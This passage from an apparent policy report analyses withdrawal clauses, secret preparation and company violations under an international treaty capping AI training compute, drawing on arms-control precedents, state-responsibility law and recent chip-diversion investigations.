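| 4 months | 9 | 43% (then complies) | 50% (then leaves) |
| 12 months | 6 | 43% (then complies) | 71% (then leaves) |

For the content government, a four-month notice period is enough to make compliance better than leaving. A small drawback is that if the chance of discovery is between 36% and 43%, the notice period leads a state that would have left openly to cheat instead. Extending the notice to twelve months changes nothing further.

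The suspicious government is the more worrying case. It doesn't want to stay in the agreement under any of these clauses, so a longer notice period only makes cheating more attractive relative to leaving openly. If the chance of discovery is 60%, it leaves openly under a four-month clause but cheats under a twelve-month one. Monitoring good enough to prevent this may cost more than either country would pay. In Gan's main example, which uses different payoffs, the most monitoring that either country would buy gave a 49% chance of timely detection.

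A government could also ignore the clause and race immediately. This is as fast as leaving when no notice is required, but it is a material breach, which gives other members legal grounds to retaliate. If defying the clause is therefore worth 8, the government would still serve a four-month notice period, because leaving that way is worth 9, but it would defy a twelve-month one. A notice period works only if the government would lose more by skipping it than by waiting.

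This is a reason to prefer a notice period close to Finke's four months, though it isn't the reason he gives. A twelve-month period makes sense only if monitoring is very good or the treaty has some way to stop a state that won't wait.

### How lawful exits have gone

The American exit from the ABM Treaty is the closest precedent, because it involved two rival powers and a limit on technology that neither had fully developed. President Bush signalled his intentions in a speech on 1 May 2001 (Rusten 2010, *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty*). The United States gave formal notice on 13 December, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Russia therefore had more than thirteen months' warning, although the treaty required only six.

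The phrase "extraordinary events" does little to restrict a government. In its notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the U.S. government cited the end of the Soviet Union a decade earlier and the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other states and groups, some of which had shown they were willing to attack the United States. These developments were serious, but most had been under way for years, and the notice included no claim that Russia had violated anything.

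The reaction to the withdrawal was mild. In December President Putin called the decision "mistaken" but not a threat to Russia (Boese, *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*). The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never entered into force. An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment (2002), one of those who had predicted an international storm of protest, admitted that none had come.

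Russia could stay calm about the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty because the United States had no working missile defence to deploy. Boese (2002) reports in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* that Russia's defence minister called the American system "virtual" and saw no need for an immediate response. A year later, in *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty*, Boese found that neither side's predictions had come true, since the withdrawal had led to neither rapid progress on missile defence nor a known arms build-up in response. That was an early verdict, and in 2018 Putin presented a new set of nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. But Russia had years to develop them. A state could have a forbidden model within days of leaving a compute cap, so its rivals would have much less reason to stay calm.

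The United States also prepared before it was free to deploy. Workers began preparing a site for interceptor missiles at Fort Greely in Alaska in 2001, and officials held a groundbreaking ceremony there two days after the treaty ended. The early work was probably lawful, since the Pentagon described Fort Greely as a test site and the treaty allowed new test sites. After the exit, the United States turned the planned test site into an operational one. A government planning to leave a compute cap could prepare in much the same way by expanding its power supply, collecting training data and testing software on permitted models. The notice period gives both that government and its rivals time to prepare.

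Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025 that they were leaving the landmine ban, the Ottawa Convention of 1997. Their parliaments had voted to withdraw, and the exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They cited the danger from Russia, which had never joined the ban. This resembles Finke's scenario, in which an outsider's strength persuades members to leave. The withdrawals also show that governments that feel threatened may still follow the rules and wait out a six-month notice period, at least when the weapon isn't decisive and allies are unlikely to punish them.

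Ukraine had no such option, because under the convention a withdrawal can't take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations instead. The convention has no provision for suspension, and the legality of the move is disputed. Blocking the lawful exit didn't in practice bind a government that believed its survival was at stake, and the argument shifted to whether Ukraine was breaking the rules.

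We can't tell from these cases how often long notice leads to cheating, because governments that leave openly are the ones that chose not to cheat. But the cases do show that lawful exits can be orderly when the government leaving loses little by waiting. In the American case, Bush could also make the decision alone. Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives sued him, arguing that he needed Congress's approval to leave, but the court dismissed the case. A compute cap could require each member to get its legislature's consent before giving notice. This would delay an American withdrawal somewhat, but would probably delay a Chinese one very little.

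### Making an exit less dangerous

Continued inspection is the easiest safeguard to justify. A state remains fully bound during its notice period, so inspectors keep their rights until the last day. A treaty can also make some obligations outlast withdrawal, because under the Vienna Convention exit ends them "unless the treaty otherwise provides". The members could agree in advance that inspectors would stay for, say, two years after any exit. They couldn't force a departing state to honour this, but expelling the inspectors would then be a violation and a clear warning. Inspectors who stayed could alert the other members to a race but couldn't stop it.

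A withdrawal clause would change the choice more if it removed the departing state's chips. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must use its notice period to move its large clusters and chip-making equipment to places abroad approved by the agreement's Executive Council, or else permanently disable them. Usually, a state leaves with everything it legally built as a member. Even after leaving, the state could face "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

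A government that wanted to race would defy the agreement or cheat rather than carry out such a procedure. The requirement could still provide a warning, because moving millions of chips takes time and a state that hadn't begun after a few weeks would have revealed its plans. The treaty could strengthen this warning by requiring the state to switch its chips off when it gives notice and ship them later. The draft also needs a safeguard against obstruction, such as removing a state's vote when it gives notice. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could otherwise block every proposed destination for its own chips.

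The penalties also favor cheating over lawful withdrawal. Under the MIRI draft, a state that leaves lawfully has to give up its large clusters, while a state caught cheating has to give up its hardware only if the Council finds a violation and decides on that remedy. An unhappy government might conclude that it has little to lose by cheating first. Scher and colleagues would probably reply that no state should be able to leave in order to build superintelligence, even lawfully. That is consistent with their aims, but it means the withdrawal clause can't also be an attractive alternative to secret violation.

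Technical controls would rely less on the departing state's cooperation. Scher and colleagues mention three that members could add: switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, locks that stop new chips from working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and data centres in third countries that could confiscate the chips. Licences have the advantage that the other members can disable the chips just by not renewing, but the licences would need to be very short. If they lasted a month, China could use its 16 million chips for up to 30 days after the last renewal, long enough for 16 runs of 10^27 FLOP. With daily licences, it could do only about half of one run. The locks would also have to withstand tampering by a government that had the chips and a whole notice period to work on them.

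Automatic penalties would reduce the time other members spend arguing. Members could agree beforehand, for instance, that all chip exports to a departing state stop on the day it gives notice. This would hurt a state that depends on foreign suppliers, but it wouldn't affect the chips already in its data centres. The penalties would have to stay milder than those for cheating or defiance. For example, a departing state could regain access to chips if it kept observing the limit after leaving.

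The members could also give themselves a right to suspend their own limits when another member leaves. If they could start training as soon as they received the notice, the notice would set off a race in which only the departing state was still bound. If everyone became free on the same date, nobody would gain a head start, and the others could use the notice period to prepare or try to persuade the state to stay. Such a right would make withdrawal less attractive to a government that expected to race alone. It would do little to deter the United States in Plan A's scenario, where the United States would start an open race with ten times as many chips as China. Scher and colleagues worry that one withdrawal could lead others to follow, and a right to suspend would make that easier. As with the threat to restart in Gan's model, the right would deter nobody if the remaining members were too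 afraid of a race to use it.

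## Can a state prepare in secret and then leave openly?

A state can do the slow or incriminating work in secret while it is still a member of the agreement, then leave once little work remains. Other governments will then think they have more time than they do. Germany, Japan, Iraq and North Korea each tried some version of this with weapons. Germany and North Korea succeeded largely because governments that knew a good deal about their plans didn't stop them. Weapons programmes usually need months or years of further work after an open break, but under a compute cap the last step might take only a few weeks.

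A state that combines secret and open violation can use hidden chips for work that takes a long time and declared chips for work that takes a lot of computing power. A notice period offers less protection against such a state, because the state may have started work years before giving notice.

Some of this preparation may be legal, because arms treaties usually limit what a state builds or owns but often have few rules about what it designs.

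| Country | What it hid | What others could see | Was the hidden work a violation? | Open break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Training and weapons work, partly in Soviet Russia | A small legal army, and many reports of more | Yes | March 1935 |
| Japan | The size of its planned battleships | Two years' formal notice | Designing them was not | End of 1936 |
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | Reactor fuel under inspection | Yes | None, because war intervened |
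| North Korea | Probably some plutonium, and later an enrichment programme | A reactor and its used fuel | Yes | January 2003 |

### Germany, 1921 to 1935

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and ten divisions, and banned military aircraft, tanks and submarines. In 1921 Germany began a secret partnership with Soviet Russia, which grew to include making banned weapons and training with them. At home, the army kept tens of thousands of extra men in what it called civilian labour battalions. In 1926 military leaders told the civilian government about their secret programmes, and they planned with its help to have an army of 21 divisions by 1938.

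Hitler's government stopped pretending to comply with the Treaty of Versailles in March 1935, when it announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. The treaty had no withdrawal clause, so this was open defiance. By then, secret work had given Germany tested designs and trained officers that it would otherwise have lacked. The navy, for instance, had developed submarines through a front company in the Netherlands. It commissioned its first new one on 29 June 1935, eleven days after Britain signed an agreement that permitted them. But Germany couldn't hide the main expansion, and its army had more than doubled before the announcement.

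Other governments had known parts of the story for years. Allied inspectors reported violations before they left Germany in 1927. In 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* revealed that the army was secretly building up an air force, and in 1931 a German court sentenced its editor and the article's author to 18 months in prison. Enforcing the treaty would have meant sending troops, which France had found costly when it occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations. Many British politicians also thought the treaty too harsh, and Britain preferred to negotiate. Its June 1935 agreement with Germany let Germany build a navy 35% as large as Britain's, far more than Versailles allowed.

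### Japan, 1934 to 1941

Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty lawfully, giving two years' notice on 29 December 1934. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Japan's navy had begun studying much larger ships in 1934 and had produced 24 designs by 1936. The class it chose, the Yamato, displaced 64,000 tons and had 18-inch guns.

These designs broke no limit, because the treaty restricted the ships that navies built and acquired. The notice period gave Japan's engineers time to work on them. They finalized the design in March 1937, and a shipyard began building the first ship that November, ten months after the limits lapsed. The ship did not enter service until December 1941.

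Secrecy therefore gained Japan little time, but it preserved surprise. American naval intelligence first learned the names of the Yamato and its sister ship in late 1942. As late as July 1945, it mistakenly thought they had 16-inch guns.

Other governments couldn't see the plans, but they were able to respond without proof. In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan whether it was building ships above the old limit, and Japan refused to say. The three had signed a new naval treaty in 1936 that allowed them to exceed its limits if an outsider did, and they used that provision to raise their own maximum to 45,000 tons. This was still 19,000 tons below the ships Japan was building.

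### Iraq, 1981 to 1991

Iraq had two potential sources of bomb material, the secret enrichment plants it had been working on since 1981 and the highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel that the IAEA inspected. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the secret plants were still far from producing anything useful. David Albright, a nuclear analyst who took part in the later inspections, reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) that Iraq's leaders then ordered a crash programme to turn the inspected fuel into a bomb within six months.

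Iraq planned to wait until after the IAEA's routine visit in November 1990 before taking the fuel, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Iraq wanted to present the world with a finished weapon. The fuel held 39.5 kg of uranium in 175 elements, according to Albright's account on exportcontrols.info. Engineers planned to process one element a day and would have needed almost six months to finish. By 16 January 1991, five months after the order, they had the extraction plant ready and had cut the ends off one element. The bombing campaign began the next day and destroyed the plant before it had extracted any uranium.

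The hidden programme made this plan possible, because Iraq already had people who had separated nuclear material in a laboratory and worked on a bomb design. Even so, Albright thinks Iraq would have needed until the summer or end of 1991 to carry it out. It still had to finish the explosive lenses and learn to turn the uranium into bomb parts. It also wanted to enrich some of the fuel further, but it lacked good centrifuge parts. Iraq had started ordering manufacturing equipment in 1988, before it had a working centrifuge, and starting early let it get many items before suppliers understood what it was doing. The UN embargo of August 1990 cut off the rest. For example, Jordan held up a machine for making centrifuge rotors.

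Other governments knew about the fuel but not about most of the programme. American intelligence estimated that Iraq could build a bomb in six months to a year if it had highly enriched uranium. But according to the IAEA, the press had speculated about secret nuclear work for years without hard information, and national governments knew only a little more. At Tuwaitha, the main research centre, Iraqi escorts led inspectors along fixed paths that avoided the secret buildings. Iraq kept hiding the programme after it lost the war over Kuwait. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* records that Iraq's declaration of April 1991 listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but left out its main enrichment plants and bomb development sites. The war had stopped the crash programme, and inspectors learned of it only in 1995, when the general who had ordered it defected.

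### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea made its first full nuclear declaration in May 1992, and inspectors soon found inconsistencies in it. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) explains that the country's plutonium and waste samples didn't match, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it had declared. It also refused to open two sites where it seemed to be storing waste. On 12 March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

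North Korea suspended this notice on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, which North Korea then denied. North Korea began cutting the IAEA's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day.

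North Korea's state news agency, KCNA (2003), argued that the suspended notice had given the country a "unique status", so the country had already served all but one day of the three months. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports that most other governments disagreed and counted three months from January, ending on 10 April.

The trick formally saved North Korea 89 days but made little practical difference. North Korea first tested a bomb in October 2006, three years and nine months after leaving, and tested another in 2009, as the International Peace Institute (2010) notes. The plutonium came from a reactor that inspectors had always known about. North Korea may have secretly built up a small reserve of plutonium, since many experts believed it already had enough for one or two bombs. In May 1994, it had unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors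 could no longer work out how much plutonium the reactor had made.

The Security Council's response was weak despite years of warning. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in April 1993, almost ten years before the exit. According to a United Nations account, the Council voted only to "invite" North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. Bunn and Rhinelander say in *NPT Withdrawal* that China blocked stronger measures both then and in 2003. The Council discussed the 2003 exit on 9 April, a day before most governments thought it took effect. RFE/RL (2003) reported that China and Russia opposed even a critical statement because they feared escalation. North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, and the Council was already divided over the invasion of Iraq.

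### What a state could finish early under a compute cap

An AI developer needs chips, power, training data, algorithms and a final training run. A state planning to leave could put much of this in place beforehand, some of it legally.

| Step | Could it finish before exit? | Would that be legal? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning data | Yes | Usually | Very little, since ordinary developers do the same |
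| Expanding the power supply | Yes | Yes | Satellites would show the construction but not its purpose |
| Developing algorithms | Mostly | It depends on the treaty | Leaks, or researchers who stop publishing |
| Hiding chips | Yes | No | Gaps in sales records, or tips from insiders |
| Rewiring declared data centres for a large run | Only in part | Not if the treaty limits their connections | Cameras and site visits |
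| A training run too large for the hidden chips | No | No | Power use, and customers losing their service |

Algorithms are the hardest to classify. The MIRI draft restricts some AI research, so a secret project to improve training methods could violate it without ever exceeding the cap. Plan A allows the research but requires companies to publish it, so keeping it secret would be the violation. A treaty that limited only the size of training runs would allow both the research and the secrecy.

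Negotiators could ban more kinds of preparation, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that this would make the agreement harder to enforce. For example, a new power line could serve a chatbot or a forbidden training run, and its owner may not have decided which.

### A worked timeline

Suppose a state wants to carry out a training run of 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the MIRI draft's limit. It has 500,000 hidden H100e and 16 million declared ones, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second as in the earlier examples. The hidden chips alone would need

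10^28 ÷ (500,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months.

The declared chips could finish the full run in 18 days, so the state saves that run for them and uses the hidden chips to develop its methods.

Suppose also that developing the methods takes 180 days and requires test runs above the cap. Rewiring the declared data centres takes 30 days, and the treaty forbids it until the state leaves. The state has already prepared its data legally. These durations are invented to show how the warning time shrinks.

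A state that hasn't prepared in secret can develop its methods and rewire its data centres at the same time once it breaks the cap or leaves, so it needs 180 + 18 = 198 days. A state that has already finished its methods needs 30 + 18 = 48 days. Giving four months' notice first adds 122 days in either case.

| Route | Days from announcement to finished model, without secret preparation | With secret preparation | Warning time lost |
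|---|---|---|---|
| Open defiance | 198 | 48 | 76% |
| Lawful exit with 4 months' notice | 320 | 170 | 47% |

Suppose the other members need 90 days to organise a response. If the prepared state defies the treaty, they will be too late even if they start immediately. If it serves out its four-month notice period, they have enough time, provided they start early enough. But they might reasonably spend those months trying to persuade the state to stay, and begin their response only when it leaves. They would then be ready on day 212, which is 108 days early against an unprepared state but 42 days late against a prepared one.

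Preparation also makes skipping the notice period more tempting. Skipping it shortens the unprepared state's wait by 38%, from 320 days to 198, and the prepared state's wait by 72%, from 170 days to 48.

The estimate of 150 days saved is probably too high. In 180 days, the hidden chips could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP of experiments, but the declared chips could do the same in less than six days. If researchers could run all their experiments at once, an unprepared state would finish developing its methods while it was still rewiring, and secret preparation would save no time. In practice, many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and people need time to understand those results. In this example, defiance could therefore cut the warning time by anywhere from zero to 76%, depending on how much of the work can be done in parallel.

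The combined route is most attractive for final runs between 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP, which are too big to do in secret but quick to do in the open. The hidden chips could do a 10^27 FLOP run in 58 days, so a state with finished methods wouldn't need to leave the treaty. For a 10^29 FLOP run, even a well-prepared state would need 211 days after an open break, including about 181 days of computing on the declared chips. That gives the other parties plenty of time to respond.

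Better algorithms would move this range. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, the hidden chips could, two years from now, take 64 days to train a model that requires 10^28 FLOP today. A state that planned to leave might find, if it waited, that it could train the model without leaving.

The example assumes the data centres already exist. If the state had to build one after leaving, that would probably add at least four months. A cap on national chip stocks helps because it can force the state to do some of the slow work after it leaves, or where others might notice.

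### How to expose the preparation

The other members could inspect more closely as soon as a state gives notice. Bunn and Rhinelander describe a similar proposal for the NPT from a panel of former ministers and presidents that advised the UN Secretary-General, which said that notice of withdrawal "should prompt immediate verification" of whether the departing state had complied. Under a compute cap, inspectors could recount the state's chips, compare them with sales records and interview its researchers in private. In the example, if inspectors found the hidden project within a month, the other members would have 140 days left and would know that they couldn't wait.

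This works only if inspectors are still in the country. Inspectors left North Korea on 31 December 2002, ten days before it announced its exit, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. If a prepared state then defied the treaty, ten days would be a fifth of the warning time. A compute cap should therefore treat the expulsion of inspectors, or a sudden loss of monitoring data, as seriously as a formal notice of withdrawal.

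Other proposals would limit a state's right to leave or what it can keep afterwards. In 2004 Germany suggested that a state violating the NPT should have no right to leave it. France wanted departing states to return nuclear equipment and materials they had acquired from others while they were members. A group of experts organised by Stanford and Princeton proposed keeping all of a departing state's nuclear materials and facilities under inspection. Under Germany's rule, North Korea's exit would have had no legal effect, but the rule wouldn't have reopened the reactor to inspectors.

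Bunn and Rhinelander also notice that it isn't clear what North Korea would have had to give back under France's proposal. It had copied its reactor from a British one whose design was public, and its uranium probably came largely from its own mines. A return rule under a compute cap would have the same problem with chips that a state made itself and algorithms that it found in published papers. It would be more useful for imported chips.

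A compute cap could include a clause like the naval one of 1936, which let the other navies respond when Japan refused to answer a question, without having to prove what Japan was building. Raising everyone's limit would be risky under a compute cap, because the members fear larger training runs. A safer version would let them rewire their own data centres but not start training. In the example, this would cut 30 days from the time they need to catch up, while leaving the cap in force.

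Insiders may be the best source on secret research, since a small team working on algorithms needs little equipment. The *Die Weltbühne* trial shows that a government can punish people who reveal its violations, so a treaty that relies on insiders has to offer them protection abroad. If researchers normally published their work, as the AI Futures Project wants, it would be easier to notice when a group of leading researchers suddenly stopped.

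### Where the comparison with weapons fails

After an open break, a weapons programme usually has to make large physical objects or dangerous materials. Japan took nearly five years after the limits lapsed to put its first new battleship into service, and North Korea took almost four to test a bomb. A state with declared data centres has already built most of what it needs, and governments that failed to agree on a response in four years are unlikely to agree on one in 48 days. The historical cases may therefore make the combined route look less dangerous than it would be for AI.

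Moving from a small test to full scale may also be easier for AI than for uranium enrichment. Iraq's magnetic separators had worked well enough in the laboratory for it to build a plant around them, but in 1990 the larger machines kept breaking down. According to Albright, their ion beams rarely exceeded two-thirds of the planned current, and the plant's first stage turned into another research project. AI developers can usually predict roughly how a large model will perform from smaller ones. But nobody has trained a model on anything like 16 million chips, and a state that had tested its methods on 500,000 could still lose weeks to faults that appear only in the full run.

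Secret AI methods may also lose their value faster than secret weapons designs. The Yamato's plans were still useful five years after Japan's engineers began them. A secret training method might be out of date within a year if researchers elsewhere were allowed to keep improving theirs, and a state's rivals could publish something better if it waited too long to leave.

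## What if the violator is a company?

A company can't withdraw from a compute cap, because only states join treaties. If it wants to train a forbidden model, it can openly defy its own country's law, move to a country outside the agreement, or work in secret. Its government may not know about a secret project, may know and do nothing, or may have ordered it. Which of these is true largely determines whether the state has broken the treaty, and a government that ordered the project has a reason to blame the company.

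### Routes, motives and penalties

Open defiance is a poor option for a company in its own country, since the government can cut off its power and arrest its managers. But the government has to act quickly, because a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in about three days, and a court hearing could easily take longer. National law would have to let officials shut down a site before a hearing.

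Moving abroad is the closest a company can come to withdrawal. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to let Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launch four satellites because it thought they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket a month later. The commission fined Swarm $900,000, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021. An AI developer would find moving abroad harder, because the MIRI draft denies chips to countries outside the agreement. But staff, code and trained models are easy to move, so a host country with its own chips could supply the rest of what the developer needed.

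A government would probably break a cap for security, while a company would do it for money or to keep up with a competitor. Secrecy is harder for a company than for a government, because selling a forbidden model to the public would reveal the violation. To keep the violation secret, the company would have to use the model privately, for example to trade on financial markets or to speed up its own research.

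Fines may not deter it. Suppose a secret run is worth $10 billion if nobody discovers it and nothing if somebody does, and that the chance of discovery is 32%, the level that deters a state in Gan's main example. A fine then has to be at least

$10 billion × 0.68 ÷ 0.32 ≈ $21 billion.

A start-up worth $1 billion can't pay that. If the most it can lose is $1 billion, cheating stays profitable until the chance of discovery reaches about 91%. Prison sentences for managers would help, since a manager can't escape prison through bankruptcy, but they work only on people the police can arrest.

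Companies also have more trouble keeping people quiet. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of exposing it in any year. With 50 such people, the project has a 61% chance of staying secret for the year, and with 200 it has only a 13% chance. A government that treats leaks as treason might cut the risk to 0.1% per person, and 500 people would then be as likely to keep the secret as 50 people at 1%. (Real leaks aren't independent, so only the comparison is informative.) A company hiding from its own government must also evade police and tax inspectors, and an employee who talks might earn a reward. If the government tolerates the project, employees have no domestic authority to report it to.

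### When does a state answer for a company?

The main rules are in a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts accept much of their content as customary law. A state is responsible for an act if the act breaks one of the state's obligations and also counts legally as the state's own. Lawyers call this second condition attribution. A private company's acts normally don't meet it, and even state ownership isn't enough by itself. The articles set out several exceptions, of which four matter most here:

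- A state answers for its own organs, such as a ministry, an army or a public laboratory, even when officials exceed their orders.
- It answers for a company that the law empowers to exercise public authority, but only for that part of the company's work. If a cloud company kept the national chip register for the government, false entries would count as acts of the state. The company's own secret training run would not.
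- It answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- It answers for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Courts have disagreed about how much control makes a state responsible for a group's actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that financing, training and equipping the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

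In the Tadić case in 1999, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test called "overall control". Under this test, a state that finances and equips an organised armed group and helps plan its military activity in general is responsible for the group's crimes, even if it never ordered them. The ICJ rejected the test in 2007, when Bosnia sued Serbia over the Srebrenica genocide, because it thought the test stretched state responsibility too far. Effective control is therefore the better guide to how the ICJ would rule, and the Tadić judges were thinking of armies, not companies. But a treaty's negotiators can choose which test to write into it.

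States more rarely adopt a private act as their own. When students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the ICJ did not consider the seizure an act of the Iranian state. But it held that the occupation became Iran's own act about two weeks later, when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and declared that it would continue.

Iran was at fault even before that, because it had a separate duty to protect the embassy and did nothing. States have similar duties to prevent other kinds of harm. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in Washington State caused by fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ found that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent the genocide, even though the genocide was not Serbia's own act.

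These duties usually require due diligence, the effort one could reasonably expect from a government given its knowledge and means. A government that tried hard and failed has not breached them. The consequences of a breach can also be mild. The ICJ awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbian efforts would have stopped it.

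### One company in three versions

Corvane is a hypothetical company based in a country that has joined a compute cap. It hides 5,000 H100e in a warehouse and trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's limit. Training takes 58 days at the usual speed.

In the first version, Corvane's managers hide the project from their government. The government has passed strict laws, keeps a chip register and pays for inspectors, but the inspectors miss the warehouse. The run is not the state's act, and the state has probably done its duty. If it had never passed a law or hired an inspector, it would have failed in that duty even if it knew nothing about the warehouse.

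In the second version, a power company reports the warehouse to a ministry in the second week. The minister wants the country to have a stronger AI industry and does not act on the report. Tolerating the run doesn't make it the state's own act, but from that week the government is breaking its duty to prevent it. If the government later defends the project and takes the model for its own use, it has arguably adopted the run as its own.

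In the third version, the ministry orders the run and supplies the chips, so the violation is the state's own, whatever Corvane's papers show about who owns the warehouse. Other states would still have to find evidence of the order.

The two control tests give different results in a case that falls between the last two versions. Suppose the ministry funds Corvane, chooses its directors and helps plan its research, but never mentions this particular run.

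| What the government did | Is the run the state's own act? | Did the state fail to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew nothing, despite serious enforcement | No | Probably not |
| Knew and looked away | No, unless it later adopts the run | Yes |
| Funded and helped to plan the company's work, without ordering the run | No under effective control, arguably yes under overall control | Yes, if it knew or should have known |
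| Ordered the run | Yes | The question hardly matters |

Under the effective control test, if a government gave Corvane money, chips and hints but never ordered the run, the run would not be attributed to the government. The government would face only the lesser charge of failing to prevent it.

Bosnia's case against Serbia took fourteen years, while Corvane needs less than two months to finish its run. A treaty should therefore require the home government to stop the run within days in every version, and leave blame for later.

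### The nuclear precedent

Each version of Corvane resembles part of the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold Iran centrifuge technology. Khan ran Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory, and he and his partners also supplied Libya and North Korea. A businessman in Dubai handled orders, European engineers provided expertise, and a Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts. In October 2003 Western governments diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying some of these parts to Libya. The factory's owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted their account.

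Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said his government had not authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. In 2008 Khan changed his story and said the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. Pakistan's government denied it. More than twenty years after the network's exposure, outsiders still disagree about whether Pakistan directed the trade, tolerated it or was deceived.

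Because Khan headed a state laboratory, his acts might count as Pakistan's even if he exceeded his orders, as long as he was acting in his official role and not as a private dealer. Even then, Pakistan would not have breached the NPT, because it had never joined. Iran and Libya had joined, and they broke the treaty by hiding what they bought. The private members of the network received light punishment. A Swiss court convicted three of the engineers in 2012, but none of them had to return to prison.

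The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state, including those outside the weapons treaties, to outlaw and control private trade in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. If the United States and China wanted a compute cap to reach companies in countries that hadn't joined, they could ask the Council for a similar resolution.

### Layers of ownership in the chip trade

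Smuggled AI chips pass through the same kinds of middlemen. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, and Tom's Hardware notes that this makes rules about the final user hard to enforce. Each company in the chain may honestly not know who its customer sells to.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business, is the best-known case. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, reported in September that Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion of hardware between 2022 and 2025, and that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. If 16 H100s cost $500,000, $4.6 billion would buy about 147,000. That is not far below the smallest hidden stock in the AI Futures Project's range for China. But Megaspeed was free to import chips into Southeast Asia, and the imports are not evidence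 that it sent any to China.

C4ADS traced much smaller amounts to Chinese buyers. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. Together these equal about 0.3% of the value of Megaspeed's imports. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips named in public records.

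The official investigation of Megaspeed has been slow. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), it began in 2024, and American officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and officials inspected the company and interviewed an executive who has since left. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026, when it added the company and six others, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule contains no finding that diversion took place.

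Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that his government was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's laws. It had also investigated the former executive but released her because it found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

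Even if Megaspeed did send chips to China, holding China responsible under the effective control test would require evidence that Chinese officials directed the diversion itself. The New York Times has reported that the former executive was in contact with China's main spy agency. If that is correct, it still doesn't show that the agency gave instructions to move chips. Having Chinese shareholders also doesn't make a company an arm of the Chinese state.

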